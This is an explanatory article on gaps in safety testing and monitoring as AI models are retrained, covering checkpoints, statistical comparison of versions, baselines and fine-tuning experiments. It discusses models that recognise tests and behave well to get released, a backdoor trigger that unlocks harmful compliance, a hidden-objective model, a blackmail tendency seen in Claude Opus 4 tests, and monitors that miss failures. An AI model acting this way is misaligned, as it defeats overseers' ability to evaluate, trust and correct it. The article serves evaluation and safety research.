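# Monitoring gaps in safety evaluation when AI models are retrained

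## What retraining changes and where testing falls behind

A safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence model can do something dangerous, or tends to do it. Developers evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and publish many of the results at release. Each result describes the version tested, but developers keep training a model before, during and after the tests. Every round of training produces a different version, and the earlier result may no longer apply to it. A monitoring gap is a period in which a version of a model is running and neither a valid evaluation nor a working monitor covers it. "Running" includes training and use by the developer's own staff, as well as public use.

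### How developers make and remake a model

A language model is a neural network. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the network's nodes affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model for use. One method, supervised fine-tuning, continues training on selected examples, such as a large set of radiological images. Another, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. Developers then combine the model with a chat interface, filters and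 other software to make a product. After release, they keep updating it, often by further fine-tuning, because this avoids repeating pre-training.

Retraining is any further training that changes a model's weights, from a new reinforcement-learning stage to a small update after release. Adding a filter or rewording the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) changes the product but does not retrain the model.

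*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop through which reinforcement learning changes a model. The current model writes answers or acts in a software environment. A reward function scores each attempt using human preferences, another model's judgement or an executable test. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward, and the adjusted model produces the next batch of attempts. Because each update changes the attempts the model learns from next, a scoring error can carry forward into later rounds.

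During a training run, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint (some developers say "snapshot"). Engineers use checkpoints to restart an interrupted run and to compare its stages, and each checkpoint gives testers a fixed version of the model to evaluate. A run can produce many checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a paper that follows how models acquire language, lists 42 from OLMo 3, an openly published model. Of those, 21 come from the first training stage, the last of these at step 1,413,814. Checkpoints from one run are closely related, and neighbouring ones may behave almost identically, but the saving schedule does not guarantee it.

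Users interact with one checkpoint combined with a system prompt and filters, and the model's name doesn't reliably identify the checkpoint. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August 2026, while users of the coding tool Codex stayed on the July version under the same name. Updates can also follow one another quickly. The index on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another to Luna dated 29 October.

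### Capability, propensity and monitoring

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as find a flaw in software or correct a faulty laboratory protocol. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". A model that has a capability can still fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time to reason, or because it refused. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on capability and tests at maximum reasoning effort.

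A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, which any model that can multiply can calculate. The model's choice is evidence of how risk-averse it is, which an arithmetic test would not measure. The distinction between capability and propensity matters for safety because harm usually requires both. In another of the paper's examples, a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Retraining could change that tendency without changing the skills, and a developer that repeated only its capability tests would not detect the change.

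A monitor is a system, often another model, that watches a model's outputs, reasoning or internal activity during real work and flags possible misbehaviour. In a post on measuring alignment (how far a model behaves as its developer intends), OpenAI described how it tracks these flags from step to step during reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Monitoring covers situations that no test designer thought of, but it has weaknesses that a fixed test does not. The mix of tasks shifts, which makes models harder to compare. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and the monitor may miss them when they do. Engineers also choose a monitor's thresholds and check its error rate on the behaviour of a particular checkpoint. If retraining changes how the model reasons or words its reasoning, the monitor keeps running with an error rate that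 was measured on an older model.

### What a score belongs to

A test score applies only to the combination of weights, prompt, harness, tasks and grader that produced it. The prompt here includes settings, such as how long the model may reason. The harness is the software, tools and instructions the model uses to attempt a task. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Only a change in the weights counts as retraining, but a change in any of the other four can move the score just as much.

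Prompts and settings can easily change from one test to the next. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes running the same knowledge test, MMLU, in two phases of training. The testers switched on the model's reasoning mode in the later phase, so comparing the phases mixes the effect of training with the effect of the mode. The prompt matters so much for propensities that researchers vary it deliberately. In the method from *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), they use different system prompts to push one model up and down a scale from −3 to +3 and estimate the model's own position from its responses.

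The harness matters most for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, explains that a test of an agent measures the harness and the model together. Tasks can also be flawed. In one coding benchmark the guide mentions, a task asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the automatic check looked in only one place, so a competent agent could fail. Graders can be wrong too. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a booking problem by using a loophole it found in an airline's policy. The test as written counted this as a failure, although Anthropic judged the solution better for the customer.

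Even with all five components fixed, a model's answers vary between attempts, so testers must choose how to summarize repeated attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time and gets three attempts. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A developer could truthfully publish 75%, 42% or 98% for the same weights on the same task, and switching rules between versions would look like a large change in the model.

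Changes in a score often have mixed causes. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on a test of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes some of the errors to the grader and the rest to what appeared to be a real regression on requests for illicit help. Sometimes the model plays no part in the change. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test, 19 days after first publishing them, because the earlier runs were misconfigured. The correction is listed in the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release. OpenAI also warns there against comparing the scores directly with most scores from older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed.

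The baseline, the earlier result a developer compares a new one with, can also change. The comparison columns in OpenAI's system cards may describe later versions of the older models, not the versions OpenAI first tested. To attribute a difference to retraining, a tester has to keep the prompt, harness, tasks and grader the same, or rerun the old checkpoint under the new conditions. Rerunning it is possible only if the developer still has the old checkpoint and can still run it.

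### A worked timeline

In this hypothetical example, a developer starts reinforcement learning on 1 March. It runs its full evaluation suite, a fixed set of tasks with the software and scoring rules, on the checkpoints of 20 March and 15 April. On 12 April, some staff begin using that day's checkpoint for their own work before anyone has tested it. Training continues until 5 May, and the developer releases the 5 May checkpoint on 10 May. It ships an update with new weights on 5 June but doesn't test the update until 20 June. A monitor runs on the model throughout. Engineers fitted it to the 20 March checkpoint and don't check it against newer weights until 1 May.

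| Kind of monitoring gap | Opens | Closes | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between tests within a training run | 20 March | 15 April | 26 |
| Internal use before testing | 12 April | 15 April | 3 |
| Training after the last test before release | 15 April | 5 May | 20 |
| An update before its retest | 5 June | 20 June | 15 |
| A monitor not yet revalidated | 20 March | 1 May | 42 |

The gap between tests matters even if nobody is using the model, because a model in reinforcement learning writes code and operates tools in its training environments. Internal use increases the risk, since staff may give the model access to real files and credentials. The gap for staff could also be longer than three days. The suite ran on the 15 April checkpoint, so its result covers staff only if they move to that checkpoint or the developer accepts the result for their checkpoint, which is three days older. A developer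 can close this gap by withholding access until the tests are done, as OpenAI did when it required alignment tests before internal use of GPT-6 Astra.

The released weights have had 20 more days of training than the tested ones, but users are exposed to the gap in testing for longer than that. The 5 May checkpoint never gets a full test, and its replacement waits 15 days for one, so for 41 days, from 10 May to 20 June, users are working with versions that nobody has fully tested. The 15 April results still carry some information about these versions, but how much depends on what the last 20 days of training did, which the developer did not measure.

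Some of the gaps overlap, which matters more than their total length. Between 12 and 15 April, staff are using weights that have no test result, under a monitor that engineers fitted 23 training days earlier and have not rechecked. If the model's behaviour has changed for the worse, neither the tests nor the monitor can be relied on to catch it. The monitor's gap reopens on 5 June, when the update changes the weights again.

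Calendar days are a rough measure of these gaps. A training run may make thousands of weight updates in a day or none for a week, and a short period in which the model has broad access to company systems can carry more risk than a long one in a sealed environment. The example also assumes that each suite finishes on the day it starts. If the full suite takes ten days, every gap that ends with a suite result lasts ten days longer.

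### Why developers do not test every checkpoint

A developer that saved one checkpoint a day in the invented run would have 66 by 5 May. If each full suite takes a week of work, testing them all one after another would take 66 weeks, for a run that lasted just over nine. More staff and computers could do some of this in parallel, but the slowest parts of a suite depend on people who are in short supply.

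Testing falls behind retraining most plainly in expert red-teaming, where people attack a model to find out how it fails. In dangerous fields, this takes specialist knowledge. For the o1 series, OpenAI gave outside experts access from early August to mid-September 2024. They tested snapshots from different stages of training, so a finding from August did not necessarily hold in September.

Human comparison groups take effort too. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI compared the model's answers to 108 questions on laboratory protocols with those of 19 scientists who had doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. A developer can reuse such a baseline for the next checkpoint, but only if the questions stay the same. Other work has to be repeated each time the test is run. For example, staff reviewed by hand each attempt that an automatic check had flagged for cheating.

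Long agent tasks use computing power as well as time, because the model may take many steps on each task and testers repeat each one to account for varying results. OpenAI also gives considerable computing power to auditor agents, which search for misbehaviour by altering a task, watching the response and trying again. It says exhaustive testing is impossible because nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet. Pausing the training run until testing catches up avoids some of the problem but delays training. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

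Standard tools do little to test safety between full tests. Zhang and colleagues tabulate the features of 14 representative software frameworks for reinforcement learning. In their table, 13 have some mechanism for checking capability gains, five have one for deciding whether to accept a version, and none has one for risk auditing, which includes checking for unsafe behaviour and regressions. The table leaves out the in-house software of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it shows only that a team starting from these frameworks has to add its own safety tests to the retraining loop.

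Most of the possible improvement would come from running cheaper tests more often. Anthropic recommends regression suites, which are sets of tasks that an agent already handles, with a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop stands out. Program-based graders make such a suite fast enough to run continuously. In the invented timeline, a nightly regression suite would cut the 26-day gap to one day, but only for failures that someone has already turned into tasks.

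## What statistics says about comparing two versions of a model

When a developer retrains a model and repeats a test with the same prompt, harness, tasks and grader, the score will probably change a little even if the model's behaviour hasn't, because its answers vary between attempts. The test also covers only a sample of the tasks the model could be given, so a change on these tasks may not hold for others. Before attributing a difference to retraining, the developer has to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. This is simple to calculate for two versions and a common kind of failure, but harder when failures are rare, when there are several updates in a row, or when the developer picks the version with the best score.

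### Comparing scores task by task

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the formula is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. Say the old version passes 60% of 400 tasks and the new one passes 64%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 3.4 points, and the four-point gain would be only 1.2 standard errors. Researchers conventionally ask for about two (more exactly 1.96) before they call a difference statistically significant.

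But the results aren't independent. Both versions attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each task:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two versions' task scores. If r is 0.7, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.9 points, so the same four-point gain is 2.1 standard errors, enough to count as significant.

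This is because correlated versions disagree on fewer tasks. At a correlation of 0.7, the new version passes about 37 tasks that the old one failed, and fails about 21 that the old one passed. If the results were independent, the versions would disagree on about 188 tasks, and a net gain of 16 could easily be due to chance. The 21 new failures also matter for safety, because they may include regressions that the overall gain hides. Zhang and colleagues describe an audit method by Harmon and colleagues that, for this reason, counts such losses separately from gains.

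The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption. Miller's illustration, with two invented models, uses correlations between 0.37 and 0.64. Two checkpoints from one training run should agree more than two unrelated models, so pairing probably helps most in the comparisons that retraining calls for. But pairing requires the old version's result on every task, so an outsider who has only the two published percentages can't do it.

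Significance in one comparison doesn't mean the suite would reliably find a change of that size. The chance that it does is called its power. If retraining really adds four points, the paired test on 400 tasks detects the gain about 57% of the time, and the unpaired test about 21% of the time. To reach the customary 80%, the developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

tasks, where δ is the smallest difference worth finding and v is the variance of the task-by-task differences. In this example v is about 0.14, which gives roughly 690 tasks for a four-point change and 11,000 for a one-point change. Miller, assuming a variance of 1/9, arrives at 969 questions for a three-point difference, and suggests that new suites contain at least 1,000.

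Running each task several times is often easier than writing new ones. Part of a score's variance comes from the choice of tasks and part from the randomness of each attempt, and making K attempts per task divides the second part by K. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, a second attempt at each task cuts the total variance by a third, and four attempts cut it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of tasks remains. A developer that only wants to know whether two versions differ on these particular tasks can ignore that remaining variance, but it still limits any claim about behaviour outside the suite. Miller advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are, because this changes the behaviour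 under test.

Related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. A suite might contain 40 harmful requests, each in ten wordings. For groups of equal size m, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)c), where c is the correlation within a group. With ten wordings and a correlation of only 0.2 in the differences, the factor is 1.67, and the gain of 2.1 standard errors shrinks to 1.3. The correction varies a lot between tests. When Miller applied the general version of the formula to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled on one reading test and rose by a tenth on another.

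These formulas also treat the weights as fixed. They can show that two checkpoints differ, but they don't account for the fact that a second run of the same training recipe might produce a different score.

### Failures too rare to see

Testers often observe none of the most serious failures. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence. So 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1%, and it takes 30,000 to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. Medical researchers call this bound the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that in 1995 Eypasch and colleagues advocated reporting upper bounds for complications that have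 not yet occurred.

Suppose retraining raises the rate of a dangerous failure fivefold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. In 1,000 trials of each version, the old one has a 90% chance of showing no failures and the new one has a 61% chance, so there is a 55% chance that neither shows any. With 6,000 trials of each, the developer will almost certainly see a failure in the new version, but would typically see three failures there and none or one in the old version, a difference too small to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rate has risen, the developer needs about 30,000 trials of each version, with around 15 failures expected from the new version and three from the old.

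Small counts can also make a large difference impossible to interpret. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, compares two ways of setting up a model, and the same arithmetic applies to two sets of weights. One set-up produced 6 safety failures in 72 cases and the other produced 1. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.116), and the 95% interval puts the first set-up's failure rate anywhere from 0.6 percentage points lower than the second's to 15.7 points higher. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the first set-up is less safe. But the result doesn't show that the two are equally safe, because a failure rate 15 points higher also fits the data.

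Two versions are even harder to compare when testers observe no harmful output from either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact interval, the Clopper-Pearson interval, has a lower limit of zero when testers observe no harmful output. Both versions' intervals therefore start at zero, and the test gives no reason to think either version is safer.

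A clean result is still evidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much. The odds that the model has the higher failure rate, p_u, and not the acceptable rate, p_s, change by a factor of

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

If a model's failure rate is either 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 10,000, a run of 1,000 trials without a failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.67. A developer that started with a 50% suspicion that the higher rate was the true one should still have a suspicion of 40%. Cutting the odds tenfold takes about 5,800 trials without a failure.

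Kaur's result also supports ordinary safety tests where harm is common. In a 520-prompt test to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, finding no harm is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as observing a single harm. The single harm becomes the stronger evidence once the higher rate falls below about 1 in 750. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

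A better attack can provide more evidence than a larger test suite. Kaur gives illustrative rates for a red-teaming campaign that elicits harmful behavior from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single unsuccessful campaign then gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed test with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the campaign's two success rates, so an attack that succeeds against 90% of both dangerous and acceptable models doesn't help the developer tell them apart.

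The 3/n bound also assumes that testers chose n beforehand. If they check the results after each batch and stop when the bound seems low enough, the chance that the bound is wrong will be higher than 5%. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a bound on the probability that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This bound stays valid no matter when testers stop.

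Their method works like a series of bets. For each candidate value u of that probability, an imaginary gambler bets that u is too high. A run with no new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λu, where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. A new kind of failure multiplies it by 1 + λ(u − 1), which is less than one. If the money grows enough, the method rejects u as too high. At the largest bet, the money grows twentyfold after about 3/u consecutive runs with no new kind of failure, which matches the rule of three. Testers can check as often as they like because, as long as u is not too high, the bets never favour the gambler and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. The full method spreads the money over many bet sizes and starting times, which helps it quickly detect when the probability has dropped below u.

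While a model stays the same, the probability of a new kind of failure can only fall, because each failure that testers find leaves fewer to discover. Retraining removes that guarantee. Li and colleagues let developers count a failure as known once they have a fix for it. If the fix is a filter on outputs, the earlier test runs still apply to the underlying model, but if it is another round of training, those runs apply only to the old weights and the developer has to start counting again.

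### Fixed and rolling baselines

A developer that updates a model many times also has to choose which earlier version to compare each update with. The obvious choice is the version in use. Zhang and colleagues describe reinforcement-learning operations in these terms: the developer tests a candidate against a reference, and an accepted candidate can then serve as the next reference. This is a rolling baseline, and it lets small losses accumulate. If each update may lose up to δ against its predecessor, the only guarantee after k updates is

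s_k ≥ s_0 − kδ

Suppose the first version handles 97% of safety tasks correctly, and each update passes if it scores at most one point below the version before it. Ten updates could all pass and still lower the score to 87%, raising the failure rate from 3% to 13%. With a fixed baseline, the developer compares every update with the first version instead. If the allowed drop is two points, updates that score 96% and 95% pass, but a third that scores 94% fails.

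Real scores are inexact. On a suite of 400 tasks, a difference of one percentage point amounts to four tasks. Even in a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.7 between the two versions' results, the 95% interval around the difference is about plus or minus 1.3 points. A developer that blocked updates only after a statistically significant drop would miss a true one-point loss about two times in three, and more often with a smaller suite.

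Non-inferiority drug trials use a stricter rule. Researchers have to show that a new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin, so imprecise evidence counts against approval. With a margin of one point, a new version of a model would pass only if the confidence interval excluded a loss of one point or more. A new version that scored the same as the old one on 400 tasks would fail, because a loss of 1.3 points would still be possible. With about 670 tasks, it would pass.

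But non-inferiority tests don't prevent the gradual decline if each new product only has to match the last. Researchers call this decline bio-creep. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers retrain approved medical software and release the updates without a separate review, if they followed a protocol it had approved in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates several possible protocols to study bio-creep in such software.

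In the simulations, the software classifies patients as having a condition or not. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than five points and at least one improves. At each step the manufacturer proposes a version, and the protocol tests it on newly collected patient data. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times.

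In the first simulation, each proposal is 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates from step to step. Any single step looks like an acceptable trade, but two steps leave both measures lower. In the second, the proposals improve for fifteen steps, then alternate between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average specificity of the version in use at the end. Sensitivity followed almost the same pattern.

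| What an update has to match | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version (rolling baseline) | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| The original version (fixed baseline) | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 78.1% | 79.9% |

With the rolling baseline, the protocol approved almost nine updates on average in the first simulation, and the software lost about seven points. The fixed baseline stopped that decline but did worse than the rolling one in the second simulation. Once the software had improved by about ten points, the original version was too easy to match, so the protocol approved updates that reversed much of the improvement. A developer that compares updates only with its first release is therefore protected against falling below that release, but can lose everything it has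 gained since.

The protocol in the last row avoided both problems. It tests a proposal against each approved version in turn, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first comparison the proposal fails. It also keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 steps below 0.2. This limit matters because the risk of error grows with repeated testing. A developer that runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad update, has a 40% chance of at least one wrong approval. Feng and colleagues also tried a variant that gives manufacturers a larger error allowance when they produce a version better than the previous best, and the results were very similar in these two simulations.

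This protection slows down good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, specificity averaged 75.3% over the run under the strict protocol and 79.0% when the manufacturer could release everything. The protocol also stopped working when the ranking of versions kept changing, because a bad update could look good at the moment of the test. In that simulation, specificity ended at 63.2%, against 77.2% with no updates allowed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) formally states that the error control holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

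Developers of language models are unlikely to meet that condition, because what people ask a model to do keeps changing. They also tend to reuse the same suite of tasks, while the simulated protocols had new data at every step. Reuse lets a developer adapt its training to the tasks, even unintentionally. Zhang and colleagues mention a training system, VACE, whose creators acknowledge this effect from reusing the same validation tests.

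Comparing an update with every accepted version takes little extra work if the developer has kept the earlier results for each task. A simpler rule, comparing the update with the first version and the best one so far, would have caught the decline in both simulations. If the suite changes, the developer also needs a reference model that has run on both suites to link their scales. For longer periods, Feng and colleagues suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic protocol in between.

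### Choosing the best checkpoint

A training run gives the developer many candidates to choose from, and the one with the best score has usually been lucky. If k checkpoints are equally safe and their errors are independent, the best score is too high on average by

bias = m_k × SE

where m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two checkpoints, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Suppose ten checkpoints would each behave safely on 95% of all possible tasks, and each takes a test of 400. The standard error is 1.1 points, so the winner scores 96.7% on average, though it is no safer than the rest.

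When the checkpoints take the same 400 tasks, chance affects their scores in partly the same way. If their scores correlate at 0.7, the winner's advantage shrinks to about 0.8 standard errors. Part of that advantage may also reflect a real difference. If true differences between the checkpoints are about as large as the chance differences, roughly half of the winner's lead will remain on a retest. The developer can remove the bias by retesting the chosen checkpoint on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

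Another solution is to choose a checkpoint using one measure and report its score on another. Zhang and colleagues describe one method that stops a training run after several consecutive declines on a test and keeps the best checkpoint so far. That checkpoint's score on the same test will tend to be too high. In a second method, the developer ranks checkpoints by the rewards they earned on difficult training examples. A separate safety suite can then give an unbiased result, as long as the random errors in the two measures are unrelated.

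### Training until the tests pass

Selection is a more serious problem when developers use test results to guide training. Gruber (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic reports testing the model throughout fine-tuning and finding little evidence of systematic deception in any snapshot. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that Anthropic appeared to be implicitly following a rule of training until the model passed enough of the tests, then releasing that checkpoint. Under such a rule, the released version always passes, so passing is weak evidence that the model is aligned.

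nostalgebraist argues that at least two kinds of unsafe model would also pass the test suite. One recognises the tests and behaves well in order to be released. The other has learned to behave well only in situations like those in the suite. Both would keep passing however many tasks of the same kind the developer added.

How damaging this is depends on what the developer does after a failed test. A forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, works through an example in which 10% of training methods produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another by a different method, Bayes' rule gives the odds for the first that passes:

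(10 : 90) × (90 : 10) = 1 : 1

So the model has a 50% chance of being aligned. The post argues that if the developer instead trains the model to pass, the probability probably stays near 10%, because training is likely to find the smallest change that gets a misaligned model through the test. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, while the 10% figure is a judgement about how training works.

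Testing several checkpoints from one run falls between these two cases. Suppose a misaligned run produces ten checkpoints, and each independently has a 10% chance of passing by luck. At least one will pass with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, while an aligned run will almost always produce a pass. If the developer releases any checkpoint that passes, a pass raises the probability that the run is aligned from 10% to only about 15%. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to pass or fail together, which would bring that probability back towards 50%.

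The post's example also depends on other favorable assumptions. If only 1% of methods work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. One commenter also doubted that the methods would succeed or fail independently. If alignment is hard, most of them may fail for the same reason, and discarding models will not help much.

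Two people who co-wrote Anthropic's alignment assessment disputed this description of their process. They said they had relied mostly on adaptive searches for bad behaviour and less on a fixed list of tests. They also said they had largely left alone some of the behaviours they found. For example, they did not train specifically against the model's tendency to blackmail people in certain test scenarios, because they did not understand its cause and thought a narrow fix would only hide it. They accepted that a similar objection still applies, because a developer could keep training until its best searches stopped finding anything. They added that the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe, and that the main argument for releasing it was its limited ability to cause catastrophic harm.

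One of the co-authors considered the early snapshots useful evidence in themselves, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development, and testers who had watched it throughout would have had more chances to notice. This reasonably answers the worry about a model that hides its aims, if the ability to hide them developed gradually. The argument is weaker for the second kind of model, which isn't hiding anything but hasn't met the situations in which it would misbehave.

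nostalgebraist's own remedy was a set of held-out tests that the developer runs only on the final checkpoint. Anthropic had no strict separation of this kind, but the co-author said that the team gave less weight to tests it had used heavily in training. A held-out test works properly only once. If the final checkpoint fails and the developer retrains to fix the problem, the test has started to guide training and the developer needs another. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the forum post, adds that holding a test back has a cost, since some measures of alignment do more good as part of training. The developer has to decide which tests to use up.

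Audits are harder to train against because auditors choose their methods as they go. Auditors may still miss faults, so researchers have tested them on models with known ones. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who built a model with a hidden objective and tested whether auditors could find it by probing the model's behaviour, studying its internal workings and analysing its training data. This tests the audit itself, whereas finding no faults in an ordinary model doesn't show whether the auditors missed any.

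Real use puts a model in situations that nobody wrote for a test. The co-authors were unsure whether they had missed important behaviours in Claude Opus 4, and one invited sceptics to look for them in the released model. Developers can get some of the evidence that real use provides before release. According to Li and colleagues, Williams and colleagues proposed running a candidate model on a stream of user interactions to estimate how often known kinds of misbehaviour occur.

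After release, there may be enough sessions to reveal even rare failures, but only if the monitor can detect them. If a monitor catches a share q of failures and flags none in n sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(qn). For example, if a monitor that catches half of all failures flags none in a million sessions, the upper bound is about 6 in a million. Both n and q apply only to one set of weights, so after the next update the developer has to restart the count and measure the monitor's detection rate again.

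## Experiments on how safety scores move during training

How often a developer has to repeat its safety tests depends on how far and how quickly the scores move during training. Researchers have measured this by testing the same model before, during and after further training. Most used small open models, because anyone can download the weights, retrain them and save a checkpoint at any step.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

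Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that retraining can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after training, they gave each model the same system prompt and 330 requests for prohibited help, and GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly also raised this share for both models.

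The damage was greater when each update moved the weights further or used fewer examples. In both models, refusals weakened most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a developer that reran only part of its suite could easily miss the damage by testing categories that had barely changed. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

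Harmful data worked much faster. Ten examples of compliance with harmful requests raised Llama's rate from 0.3% to 50% in only five weight updates. No realistic testing schedule is that frequent, so a developer also has to check what goes into the training data. Even a test run right after training can miss a change that depends on a cue missing from the test suite. Qi and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when three particular words followed them. The share of its answers that got the worst grade was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the three words added.

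Further training doesn't always weaken refusals. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes training agents for safety and then for helpfulness, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. The effects of the safety training persisted through the helpfulness training, although safer models tended to be less helpful across all set-ups. The experiment started from four models, none close to the state of the art.

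### How much of a change is chance

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked how much these results would vary if someone repeated the same training. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, using versions of the data without safety-related questions. They trained for five epochs, saved a checkpoint after each epoch, and repeated every run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. They then measured the share of requests each checkpoint fulfilled on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories.

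With every combination of model and data, that share rose well above the original model's, then stayed level or kept rising. The size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Five equally safe models tested on 440 requests would typically score within five points of each other. The seeds therefore probably produced models that differed in safety, although the widest gap among many comparisons is partly luck.

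Scores also differed between repeated tests of a single model, and varied more after fine-tuning than before. Temperature had a smaller effect. Llama fulfilled more requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral showed no clear difference. Llama's ranges across five seeds overlapped so much between the two temperatures that a researcher using only one seed could have reached the opposite conclusion.

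In another experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions but replaced the answers with Llama's own. Training on these did far less harm, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions the model was safer than the original. How far the new data differs from what the model would already have written therefore matters more than the number of training steps, which is a poor guide to when a retest is due.

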